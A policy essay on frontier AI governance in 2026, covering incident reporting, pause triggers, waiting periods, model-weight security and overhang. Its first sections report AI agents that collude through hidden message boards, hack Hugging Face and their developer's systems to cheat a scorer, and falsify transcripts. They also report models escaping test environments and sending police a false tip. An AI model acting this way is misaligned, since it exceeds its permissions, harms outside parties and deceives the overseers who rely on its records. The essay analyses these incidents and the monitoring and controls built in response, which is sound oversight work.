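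Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They found ways to leave each other messages and reach the internet, then worked together to cheat. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimated that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets for other developers. Some agents refused to take part. Others went ahead even though they recognized that the attack was outside their task, and one hesitated until another agent posted "GO".

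The attack could not have helped them. Most of the agents already had the right code, but they believed OpenAI's scorer would reject a code obtained by cheating, and they hoped to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer did not check whether an agent had cheated to get the code.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. It disclosed on July 16 that an AI agent system had broken in, but it didn't know whose model was responsible, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reported. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether OpenAI's data was affected. On July 19 a security alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate agents that were by then attacking OpenAI's own systems. They connected the two events on July 20 and told the public a day later.

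The harm was limited. The agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face servers, obtained passwords and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. Amodei thought it would be a mistake to take comfort from this. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm with similar motives could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

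### The warnings OpenAI had

OpenAI could have stopped the agents two weeks before they got into Hugging Face. On June 27, staff traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and found that the agents were using an internal system as a message board. The on-call team advised that the test didn't need to stop, according to OpenAI's technical report. On July 5, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of that system. They took the system offline and repaired it, and the hacking tests resumed on July 7. In late May, another team had seen agents using the message board and reaching the internet, but the leaders handling the July problem didn't understand the board's significance.

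OpenAI had much of the information it needed, but no rule for when that information should make it stop. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, by the security firm Recorded Future, argues that the incident should worry people, but not for the reasons OpenAI gives. The June decision supports this reading. But the agents also found previously unknown software flaws, and even a well-run company can't prepare for every such flaw.

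The incident gave people who wanted slower AI development a concrete example. Amodei urged all frontier companies to act as if the incident had happened to them. OpenAI called it a "warning shot" and said it would pace capabilities when necessary to keep safeguards ahead of the risks. In late August, OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold.

### Incidents at Anthropic

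Anthropic's models hacked three organizations during tests, and two of them never noticed, according to Chan (2026) in *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*. The search that uncovered those break-ins missed a fourth, from January, because it left out some of the relevant transcripts. Anthropic found that one in August while gathering records for METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

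In October Anthropic disclosed less serious violations on real websites. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required a token or a fee, and got around limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal and briefed the White House.

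In the best-known case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up sample tasks on random web pages and carrying them out. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip. The tip claimed to recall someone "matching the description", although the page gave no description, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or enter personal data, but had not forbidden it to submit forms.

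The tip was marked as spam. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reported that police learned of it on October 7, when Anthropic told them. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police said the tip took two months to detect and report, and called the delay "unacceptable".

### What the companies monitor now

OpenAI already had chain-of-thought monitors, but they weren't running on the July tests. The company says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident.

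By late August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and testing in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol used tools. For Astra-class models, the requirement covered all tool use. In October, METR reported gaps in the system OpenAI used in July to monitor its internal agents.

A capability cutoff makes sense when monitoring is expensive, but a company also needs some check on any model that can act on the live internet, however weak. The false police tip came from one of Anthropic's small models.

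Anthropic has a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. It blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. After the October incidents, the company switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behavior.

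OpenAI relies more on people. When a severe alert comes in, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This is a much better default than the one in June, when the test continued because nobody thought they had to stop it. But 30 minutes is a long time for agents that exchanged an average of more than 500 messages an hour during the July attack. OpenAI is working on tools that would end a test automatically if nobody responds.

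Agents may also tamper with the evidence. Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts evaluated, making it look as though they had run a different command. The falsification was small in scale, but an auditor checking whether agents did forbidden work during a pause needs at least one set of records that the agents can't change.

### What an incident standard should contain

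METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and have outsiders investigate or review the most serious ones, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reported. For this to work, companies need a shared scale of severity. The scale below is only an illustration, with cases from 2026:

| Severity | Example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Controls stop an attempt | An agent's failed attempt to reach the internet in May | Log it and include it in a regular summary |
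| Controls fail, with effects only inside the company | The message board that staff found on June 27 | Stop the run and tell senior safety staff the same day; tell outside evaluators within three days |
| An agent affects outsiders but does little harm | The false police tip | Tell those affected within a day and the regulator within three |
| Agents break into outside systems, or the company can't confirm that it has stopped them | The Hugging Face attack | Withdraw the model, tell those affected and the government at once, and admit outside investigators |

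Under this scale, OpenAI would have stopped the ExploitGym run on June 27. OpenAI is now writing its own severity levels and rules on who must respond, who can pause or end an activity, and who can approve restarting it.

Staff should be able to reach the person with authority to withdraw a model, or a deputy, at any hour, and that person should not need permission from whoever is responsible for the model's launch. That person also needs a complete list of where the model is running. By July 23, OpenAI's staff reported that they had shut down everything that used the family of models behind the attack. On July 29 they found and shut down another version. In a real pause, that version could have kept running for six days after the company certified that it had paused.

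A company could rehearse a shutdown by choosing a model without warning and timing how long staff take to stop every copy. It could then repeat the exercise with a model that employees rely on every day. If engineers can't work without that model, or if it also runs the monitoring software, the company should find out before an emergency.

Staff need protection too, because the first person to see a problem may be a junior engineer whose report would delay an important run. They should be able to bypass their manager and report to the safety team, the board or a regulator without risking their jobs. Incident reports should also explain what managers knew and decided. Zvi's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026) criticized OpenAI's own account for showing little reflection on its decision-making and safety culture.

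### Reporting laws and the hotline with China

Companies already have some legal duties to report incidents:

| Rule | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027 | 72 hours |
| The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm, with 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach |

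California's deadline is the slowest for most incidents, and its definition is narrow. An incident generally counts only if it involves death, injury or a catastrophe, or if a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so OpenAI's duty to report it would probably have depended on whether the falsified transcripts met the deception test. The European code covers cyberattacks more clearly, but the law behind it mainly concerns models on the market, and the main model involved in July was an internal prototype. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, but chiefly employees whose job is to manage these risks, so it might not cover an engineer who discovers one by chance.

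A reporting deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident does not address slow detection. Anthropic could have told the police within an hour of finding the false tip and still been weeks late. Reports should therefore give the dates of both the incident and its discovery, so that regulators can see which companies are slow to detect incidents.

The United States and China have also taken steps toward an incident reporting hotline, which Amodei welcomed in November. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking an escaped agent for a deliberate attack. It could also help during a pause by both countries, when each would want a quick explanation of any suspicious activity. But a government can only pass on what its companies tell it, so the hotline depends on domestic reporting.

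### Should an incident trigger a pause?

Incidents are attractive as triggers for a pause because they are concrete. Companies can argue for months about whether AI has doubled the pace of research, but they can't easily deny that agents broke into someone's servers. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training after incidents in 2026, although no agreement required it. Companies could agree beforehand that if a model breaks into a system without authorization, they will stop work with that model until outsiders have established the cause.

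Companies might then report fewer incidents or search for them less thoroughly. Anthropic found its fourth break-in by going back through its records, and a rule based on the number of incidents would have penalized it for searching. Outside investigators feel this pressure too. Wijk and colleagues wrote that concern about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, though they stood by their conclusions. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* on the forum LessWrong suggested making outside investigation compulsory above a set severity, so that it would not depend on companies' willingness to invite investigators.

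Aviation has partly solved the problem of getting people to report their own mistakes. American pilots can report mistakes confidentially to NASA, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. AI companies could similarly be spared fines for incidents they report promptly, and face much larger fines when someone else discovers the incident first. Prompt reporting can't exempt a company from a pause, though, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when its developer reports the incident.

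Who has to pause after an incident also affects companies' incentives to report it. A company that must pause alone loses ground to its rivals, so it has a strong reason to keep quiet. Requiring every company to pause avoids that problem, but a company that is falling behind might then welcome an incident. A reasonable compromise is to stop the model involved and require every other frontier company to search its own records for the same problem by a fixed date. Anthropic ran such a search voluntarily in July and found three break-ins.

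Even a well-designed trigger of this kind comes late if it requires harm to people outside the company. If Amodei is right about how quickly such swarms could become dangerous, the agreement should also cover failures that stay inside a company, such as the one OpenAI's staff found on June 27.

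## Waiting periods and delayed training runs

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some training in the summer of 2026 because something had gone wrong. A company can also pause for a few weeks when nothing is wrong, to practice before a pause becomes urgent. It can wait a while before using a finished model in its research, or delay its next big training run. Anthropic announced both measures on November 30, 2026.

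A waiting period is a fixed time after training during which a company may not use a new model to improve later ones. It slows recursive self-improvement, because a better model can't immediately speed up work on the next. It also gives people time to examine the model before the company uses it to develop the next one.

*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) quotes Amodei describing recursive self-improvement as a range of activities. At the harmless end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters data or to speed up calculations on their chips. At the other end, a model would build its successor without human involvement or understanding, which he thinks no company should allow. He sees a waiting period as a way to draw a line somewhere between the two. He wants legislation to set the period at perhaps 60 to 90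 days at first and to let a government agency lengthen it substantially.

### What Anthropic did

Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" for research aimed at making future models more capable. Amodei calls this an experiment. He said that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

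The delayed training run is a bigger step. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November but moved the start to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei said that no incident had prompted this, and that the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) and some headlines described the six weeks as a delay to a model's release. A release delay would restrict the company less, because it could still use the trained model internally.

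*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) cites a footnote to Amodei's essay, which says that the company continued smaller-scale research and that this would make up for "some (but far from all)" of the delay. If the chips reserved for the training run went to small experiments instead, researchers may have temporarily had more computing power than usual.

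Anthropic used the time mainly for security and alignment. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work from the teams that build its models. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the company was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders. Amodei said the delay had also helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

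That figure shows that a company can find plenty to do during a short delay, but not how much safer Anthropic became, because many of the 18,000 issues could be trivial. A count of the serious ones, and of those still open, would be more informative. It's also unclear how much of this work depended on the delay, since the company had begun moving staff in earlier months.

Amodei also disclosed two earlier holds. Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, weren't good enough for more capable models. It had also limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. This second hold resembled a waiting period, except that its length depended on the work rather than a set number of days.

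Outsiders have confirmed very little of this:

| Step | What outsiders know |
|---|---|
| 14-day wait | No published check; one would require internal records of how Anthropic uses the model |
| Training delay of at least six weeks | No published check; one would require training records |
| More than 18,000 security fixes | No published check of the number or of how serious the issues were |
| Limit on employees' use of one model | No published check |
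| Hold on general release | Anyone can see which models are on sale, but not why others aren't |

METR's November 5 assessment of Anthropic's pace addressed a different question and came out before Amodei announced any of these steps. But METR's team now has the access it would need to check most of them. When Anthropic announced that access in October, it gave compute and training information as examples of what it can't publish but will share with evaluators. Those records would show whether the company has delayed its training run, and METR could confirm the delay in one sentence without revealing anything about the model.

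### How much a wait slows progress

Suppose that each generation of models takes *T* days to build, and that work on the next generation can't begin until a wait of *w* days is over. Progress then continues at this fraction of its normal pace:

*T* / (*T* + *w*)

If a generation normally takes 90 days, a 14-day wait extends the cycle to 104 days and slows progress by about 13%. A 60-day wait slows progress by 40%, and a 90-day wait slows it by 50%.

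The true effect is smaller, because researchers don't sit idle during the wait. They keep working with the previous model. If the new model makes them *s* times as fast as the old one does, the cycle lasts:

*T* + *w* × (1 − 1/*s*)

METR's pilot comparing Fable 5 with Opus 4.6 puts *s* at roughly 1.8. At that value, a 14-day wait extends a 90-day cycle to only 96 days, slowing progress by 6% to 7%. A 90-day wait extends it to 130 days, slowing progress by 31%. These estimates may still be too high, since the pilot covered only one task and the two models were not consecutive.

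However, a fixed wait becomes more restrictive as AI speeds up research. The table goes back to the simpler assumption that work stops during the wait:

| Normal time per generation | Slowdown from a 14-day wait | Slowdown from a 60-day wait | Slowdown from a 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | 7% | 25% | 33% |
| 90 days | 13% | 40% | 50% |
| 30 days | 32% | 67% | 75% |
| 10 days | 58% | 86% | 90% |

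The simpler assumption is also more accurate in the fast cases. If a new model made researchers ten times as fast as the old one did, their progress with the old model during the wait would be small by comparison.

A 90-day wait would therefore let each generation of models help build the next at most about four times a year, however fast the models worked. A 14-day wait would allow 26 rounds a year, which would hardly slow development today but might if AI systems did nearly all the research.

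A company could still finish new models more often than that by preparing several at once, each built with help from models that had already completed their waiting period. The wait therefore limits how quickly one model can help build the next, while progress from human ideas or more chips continues as before.

### The nine-month rule

The AI Futures Project would go much further than Amodei and allow only models that finished training at least nine months earlier to assist AI research.

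METR found that time horizons double about every 3.6 months. If that trend holds, a 14-day-old model has a time horizon about 92% as long as the newest model's. The figure falls to 57% at 90 days and 18% at nine months. In early December 2026, the nine-month rule would have let Anthropic's researchers use Opus 4.6, released in February, but not Opus 5.5 or anything else the company had released since September.

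The AI Futures Project modeled the nine-month rule and compared it with its own proposal to reserve most computing power for customers and published safety research. In the model, the nine-month rule led to faster progress at low levels of capability and slower progress at high levels, where the group most wants extra time. The group still thinks a well-run limit on risk would distribute the time better than either rule, because a regulator could slow companies down when the danger was greatest.

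The rule also has a political advantage, because it would have a much larger effect if AI is about to greatly speed up its own development than if it isn't. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will matter much can easily accept the rule, since they would expect it to change little. A fixed cut in research compute would be harder for them to accept, because it slows companies down either way.

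Under a nine-month rule, the public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, whereas researchers now usually get it first. The AI Futures Project considers this change an advantage because society would have time to respond. But employees who use a model every day find problems that tests miss, so a company that released a model without that experience might release it with more flaws.

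Early release would also be a problem if only one company had to wait, because its rivals could use the new model in their research before the company itself could. A rule that covered every frontier company and every model, regardless of who made it, would prevent that. It would also stop a company's researchers from using a competitor's new model while they waited to use their own.

### What can continue, and who would know

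Anthropic's rule restricts only research "aimed at improving the capabilities" of future models. During the 14 days, the new model could apparently still look for security holes, help with alignment research or serve customers. These are sensible things to allow, but the word "aimed" makes the rule depend on the purpose of the research. A safety project that used the new model to build a better training environment might be allowed to proceed, though it would probably have to wait under the broader definition of capabilities work that Dean and Larsen use.

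Testing needs an exception, since the wait is partly for examining the model. But tests of research ability require the model to do research. If a company asks the model to speed up a training script and it finds a better method, the company has gained that method during the wait. Testers could avoid most of this by using old problems with known answers, and could keep the results from the teams that train models until the wait is over.

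The AI Futures Project would like exceptions for testing, safety research and monitoring, but would drop them if they made the rule too complicated or too easy to evade. Dropping the monitoring exception could force a company to rely on a weaker monitor, because the new model may be the best available at spotting misbehavior by other agents.

Compliance with a waiting period is easier to check than most promises about AI research. Dean and Larsen propose using their workload logs to verify it. An auditor would look up when the model finished training, pull every record of its use over the following days, and follow the links to any research jobs it had started. If the rule allowed no internal use, there should be no records. If it allowed exceptions, the auditor would have to read a sample of the work and decide what it was for. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could learn to do this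 with some practice.

The start date is easier to dispute, because companies often keep training a model for months after it first becomes useful. A company could use a partly trained version for research and start counting the 14 days only when training officially ended. The rule should therefore cover every saved version of a model and any smaller model that the company trains on the model's answers.

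A company could also avoid the wait by improving its models in small steps. Amodei's proposed law would cover models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a company might argue that no single update was significant. Rojas noted that Anthropic released Opus 5.5 in September, Haiku 5.5 in October, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9. One remedy would be to compare each new model with the best one that has completed its wait, rather than with the one released a few weeks earlier.

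Since Anthropic calls its rule an experiment, it should publish the results. It could report how often staff asked for exceptions, whether anyone broke the rule, and how much research slowed during the 14 days. The slowdown would also help show how much AI is speeding up research, because the company would lose its best model and then get it back. Staff might postpone the tasks that suit the new model best, which would exaggerate the slowdown, but Anthropic could check for that by giving some staff fixed tasks.

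### Whether 14 days is a gesture

Häggström, a Swedish mathematician, called the 14-day offer so inadequate that it nearly left him speechless. He assumed that six more generations of Claude would pass before Anthropic lost the ability to stop its models, and that no progress would happen during the waits. Even then, the rule would delay that point by 6 × 14 = 84 days. He compared it to slowing a car from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. The drop in speed is about 6%, close to the estimate above that allows for help from older models.

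Six waits of the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends would add up to 12 to 18 months. In September he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. By that standard, the wait he recommends might be long enough, but the one Anthropic adopted is far too short.

A 14-day wait also leaves little time to learn anything. METR could barely measure the model's time horizon in 14 days, and its 11-week study of Anthropic would fit into a 90-day wait but not a 60-day one. Anthropic's wait also ends after 14 days even if the tests are unfinished or have found something worrying. The company would do better to treat 14 days as a minimum and keep the model out of research until its evaluators have finished.

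Amodei replies that even a limited delay prevents a new model from immediately starting work on the next generation. He is right, and the delay has some value as practice because the company has to build the controls that a longer wait would need. Once staff can block a model from research for 14 days, blocking it for 90 mostly requires willingness. Amodei also wrote in his September essay that progress would still seem fast under pacing, so he never promised a dramatic slowdown.

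Other critics object to the policy behind the wait. In June, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard argued that a leading company that wants a slowdown should keep its best model out of its own AI research (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard doesn't want a slowdown and would rather make self-improvement open to everyone. But he thought Anthropic was acting against its own position by using its best model for research while restricting others from doing the same. The new rule meets this objection for only two weeks per model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, calls even the standard Anthropic wants its rivals to match "woefully inadequate".

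### What a short delay costs

A company that waits alone gives its rivals time to catch up. Amodei acknowledged this when he defended the training delay, calling six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). If Anthropic led by three months, a six-week delay would take up half its lead, minus whatever time its smaller experiments recovered. The training delay is therefore a much more serious commitment than the waiting period, which adds six days to a 90-day cycle by the estimate above.

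It also explains why Amodei wants a law. A waiting period that applied to every American company would delay them all but leave their order roughly unchanged. He would also go beyond waiting periods. Johnson reports that he would rather make companies hold back training and deployment until their safeguards are ready than limit research compute, because holding them back rewards companies for building safer technology. He suggested that Congress could let the federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence decide when such a pause is warranted. He still rejects a general pause, but this policy would pause any company whose safeguards weren't ready.

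The early evidence on commercial cost is encouraging. Rojas found no sign that Anthropic would withdraw or change any existing model, so customers lost nothing. Investors didn't seem to mind either. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement, less than two weeks after they began trading. The week before, the shares had dipped below their offering price of $83.

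One morning's share price is weak evidence, though. Weekend rumors that Anthropic had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption could also have affected the price. Investors may also have thought six weeks was too short to matter, in which case their reaction doesn't show how they would treat a delay long enough to worry a rival.

An American rule would not bind Chinese companies. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back. The AI Futures Project put the American lead at four to eight months in August 2026, but estimated that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies halted completely, because much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods. A six-week delay would fit within that year, but a 90-day wait for each generation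 would use it up after four generations if American companies made no other progress while they waited.

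## Theft and stored-up progress that could undo a pause

A pause can fail if, while the leading companies are paused, a rival steals their models or research methods, or trains its own model on the answers their models give to customers. It can also fail if companies come out of it with an overhang (a stock of unused chips, methods or finished models) and advance rapidly as soon as the limits are lifted.

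### Which thieves companies can stop

In 2024 Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels for model weights in a report for RAND, a policy research organization. Each level should stop a stronger kind of attacker:

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies |
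| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states |

Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm whose chief executive co-wrote the report, reports 38 distinct ways to attack. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares the top-level attacker to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who can spend several years and up to $1 billion on the operation.

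In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic said it protects its more capable models against most attackers that aren't states, such as criminal groups and corporate spies. That claim didn't cover state programs that specifically target the company, about ten other groups with similar resources, or "sophisticated insiders", meaning anyone who has lasting access to the systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. Since SL3 covers insiders, Anthropic's protection then seems to have fallen somewhat short of it.

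Other companies are probably in a similar position. A speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, guessed that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. In August the AI Futures Project said American companies were far from secure against states. A state that wanted a particular model badly enough could probably get it.

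Some defenses take advantage of the size of the weights, which can run to several terabytes. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its sensitive systems, which slows a theft and gives staff a much better chance of noticing it. Copying two terabytes would take about four and a half hours at a gigabit per second, but more than 18 days at 10 megabits per second.

### Why protection has to come first

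Thiergart and colleagues propose keeping the most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit in even more isolated enclaves, each inside a single building, and large transfers between enclaves would be made on encrypted disks. Two people would have to approve critical operations. These restrictions could rule out training a model across several distant data centers, which companies may want to do for their largest runs.

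A company can't set up SL5 security in the week it decides to pause, because it has to construct shielded buildings, vet staff and persuade chip makers to add security features that take years to develop. The task force behind the standard wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch it on within six months of choosing to, which it says requires starting now. Six months is much longer than any of the pauses of 2026, so a short emergency pause would end before the protection was working. Anthropic fixed many security problems during its training delay, but such fixes don't replace new buildings and chips.

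The timetable may also be too slow. The standard is mainly for a company close to fully automating AI research, and OpenAI expects to have automated researchers by 2028.

Companies have a weak incentive to pay for this security. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out that each extra layer of protection costs much more than the last, while most of the benefit goes to society. It argues that private firms cannot provide SL5 on their own and that governments should help, for instance by sharing the cost or guaranteeing to buy the result.

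Strong security also conflicts with a pause in which companies keep serving customers. A model on a network with no outside connections can't answer customers' questions. A company could keep its unreleased models on such a network, but the models it sells would have to stay on more exposed machines.

### Research methods are harder to guard

A thief who can't get a model's weights may instead steal the methods that produced them. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, July 2026) provides a separate framework for protecting these methods. It identifies 44 ways to attack and again defines five security levels. Limits on data transfer give little protection, because a thief can learn some methods from a few lines of code, a short conversation or a glimpse of a screen.

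Their main remedy is compartmentalization, meaning each employee knows only what their job requires. At the lower levels, this extends ordinary corporate security. At the top two levels, companies may need isolated facilities, intensive vetting, and restrictions on remote work, travel and communication.

Those restrictions would slow research, which matters less if the company has stopped trying to make its models more capable. But they would also slow safety researchers, who need to know how the models work. A pause may also cause leaks, because researchers who can't train new models have a reason to leave for a company or country that hasn't paused, and they would take their knowledge with them.

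### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, requires no break-in. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) explains that it also saves most of the cost of developing the same abilities from scratch. Companies can put hidden statistical marks in their models' answers to detect copying later, or alter the answers slightly to make them less useful for training. But *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many current defenses are likely ineffective against someone who trains the copy further.

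Anthropic says that distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. The company has a commercial interest in stopping its competitors from using distillation, but the claim is plausible because a model that learns only from another model's answers will tend to fall short of that model. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says smuggled chips and access to American computing power through data centers abroad also help Chinese companies stay close.

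### Slowing the leader slows those who copy it

A rival that depends on copying will slow down when the leader does. The AI Futures Project estimates that China is four to eight months behind and would need about a year to catch up if American companies halted, which suggests roughly how large the slowdown would be. A rival six months behind would catch up in six months at its present speed, so if it needs 12, its speed must fall by half once it has nothing new to copy. The same calculation gives a fall of two thirds for a four-month gap and one third for an eight-month gap.

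The risk of theft changes the usual argument that a pause gives away the lead. Suppose the leader is six months ahead and keeps racing for a year with poor security. If a rival then steals its newest model, the leader loses its lead, and both have a model a year more advanced than today's. Suppose instead that the leader pauses for six months to improve its security. If the rival progresses at half speed, it gains three months. The leader then resumes only three months ahead, but its models are much harder to steal.

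A rival could still steal today's model during the pause, before the new defenses were ready. The rival would then have caught up with the leader, but with a model less dangerous than next year's would be.

Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, makes a similar case for the research organization Forethought, calling the American lead "functionally illusory" if others can copy it overnight. He puts more weight on chips, and thinks those in the United States have about nine times the computing power of China's. A thief who stole the best model could run far fewer copies of it than the United States could. This is reassuring about economic and military competition, but less so about misuse or loss of control, for which a few copies of a dangerous model might be enough.

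### Three kinds of overhang

AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* defines overhang by how quickly leading companies could improve their systems if they wanted to and had permission. What builds up depends on the limit:

| What builds up | Limit that causes it | How fast a company could use it |
|---|---|---|
| Spare compute | A cap on research compute or on the size of training runs | Days to reassign the chips, then weeks or months to train a model |
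| Unused algorithms | A limit on pretraining loss or on large training runs, if research continues | About as long as the next training run |
| Finished models | A waiting period before a model may help with research, or a hold on its release | Almost at once |

**Spare compute** can grow quickly. If a company's computing power quadrupled during a one-year pause, and the company then gave research the same share of it as before, it would have four times as much computing power for experiments. By Greenblatt's formula for research speed, that alone would make its algorithms improve about 1.9 times as fast as before the pause. Its training runs could also be four times as large.

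Chips that a company never bought are a much smaller problem. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that developers could reserve enough cloud computing for a training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's within hours or days, but that buying tens of thousands of chips took about half a year.

**Unused algorithms** would build up during a pause because researchers would keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) found that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year of research during a pause would let the first training run afterward achieve as much as a run 2.8 times as large would have before. The 90% confidence interval for the halving time is wide, from two to 22 months, so the gain could be as little as 1.5 times or as much as 64.

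OpenAI may already have released an overhang of this kind in early 2026, if gw is right about why its pretraining loss fell so suddenly.

**Finished models** are the quickest to use, because somebody only has to grant access. If a nine-month waiting period ended overnight, researchers would have models with time horizons more than five times as long, if METR's trend holds. But this stock never holds more than nine months of models, however long the rule lasts, whereas chips and algorithms keep piling up for as long as a cap stays in place.

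Larsen and colleagues compared these limits for the AI Futures Project in December 2026. They concluded that a limit on loss stores up algorithms, a limit on research compute stores up chips, and a waiting period stores up capable models. Their chart assumes a cap on general capabilities. Pachocki's proposed limit on loss would store up a little less because it wouldn't restrict reinforcement learning. Larsen and colleagues think a company that broke the limit might return to roughly the path it would have followed without one, but they don't assume it would overshoot that path.

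### Whether the jump cancels the benefit

One objection to pausing, which Karnofsky raised in 2023, is that AI abilities could jump when the pause ends. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* explains that a jump would be bad for safety because researchers would have less time with the most advanced models and society would have less time to get used to each level of ability. AI Impacts wrote that it might be better not to pause if rapid catch-up were certain, but that nobody knows whether it would happen.

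Larsen and colleagues' test, whether the faster progress later outweighs the time gained, can go either way, as a simple timeline shows. Suppose AI normally becomes dangerous after 24 months. The last six months of that progress are the most useful for safety research, because models by then closely resemble the dangerous ones and can help with the work. Companies pause for 12 months and then resume at various speeds:

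| Scenario | AI becomes dangerous | Time at earlier levels | Time in the last stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pause | Month 24 | 18 months | 6 months |
| Pause at month 12, then normal speed | Month 36 | 30 months | 6 months |
| Pause at month 12, then double speed | Month 30 | 27 months | 3 months |
| Pause at month 12, then four times normal speed | Month 27 | 25.5 months | 1.5 months |
| Pause at month 20, then four times normal speed | Month 33 | 18 months | 15 months |

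Every pause delays the danger, even with a large jump afterwards. But the early pause followed by double speed gains nine earlier months and loses three in the last stretch, so it does harm if a late month is worth more than three early ones. With a jump to four times normal speed, it does harm if a late month is worth more than about 1.7 early ones.

The pause at month 20 is better at any exchange rate because the extra time falls in the last stretch. This supports the AI Futures Project's preference for slowing down most at high levels of capability, and Amodei's view that extra time is worth much more now than it was in 2023. But nobody knows when the last stretch begins, so a company that waits for the ideal moment to pause could easily miss it.

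The timeline also leaves out a risk of going slowly. Gan notes that taking compute from capabilities research lengthens exposure to the risks at each level. If current models can already cause serious harm, a year spent with them is a year of exposure to that harm. The example also assumes that companies at most catch up with their old path. If they bought extra chips during the pause to win the race afterwards, AI could in principle become dangerous sooner than with no pause.

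### Keeping the stock small

The most direct remedy for unused algorithms is to limit the research that produces them. Such a limit would be hard to enforce because auditors can spot a huge training run but not every useful experiment on a few chips. Barnett (2025) found that a cap of eight H100 chips would still have allowed half of the 36 pretraining improvements he studied.

Making companies publish their research would also discourage it. The AI Futures Project recommended this for all AI research under an international agreement. If only the United States slowed down, it would apply the rule only to safety research, because publishing everything would give American methods to countries that hadn't slowed down.

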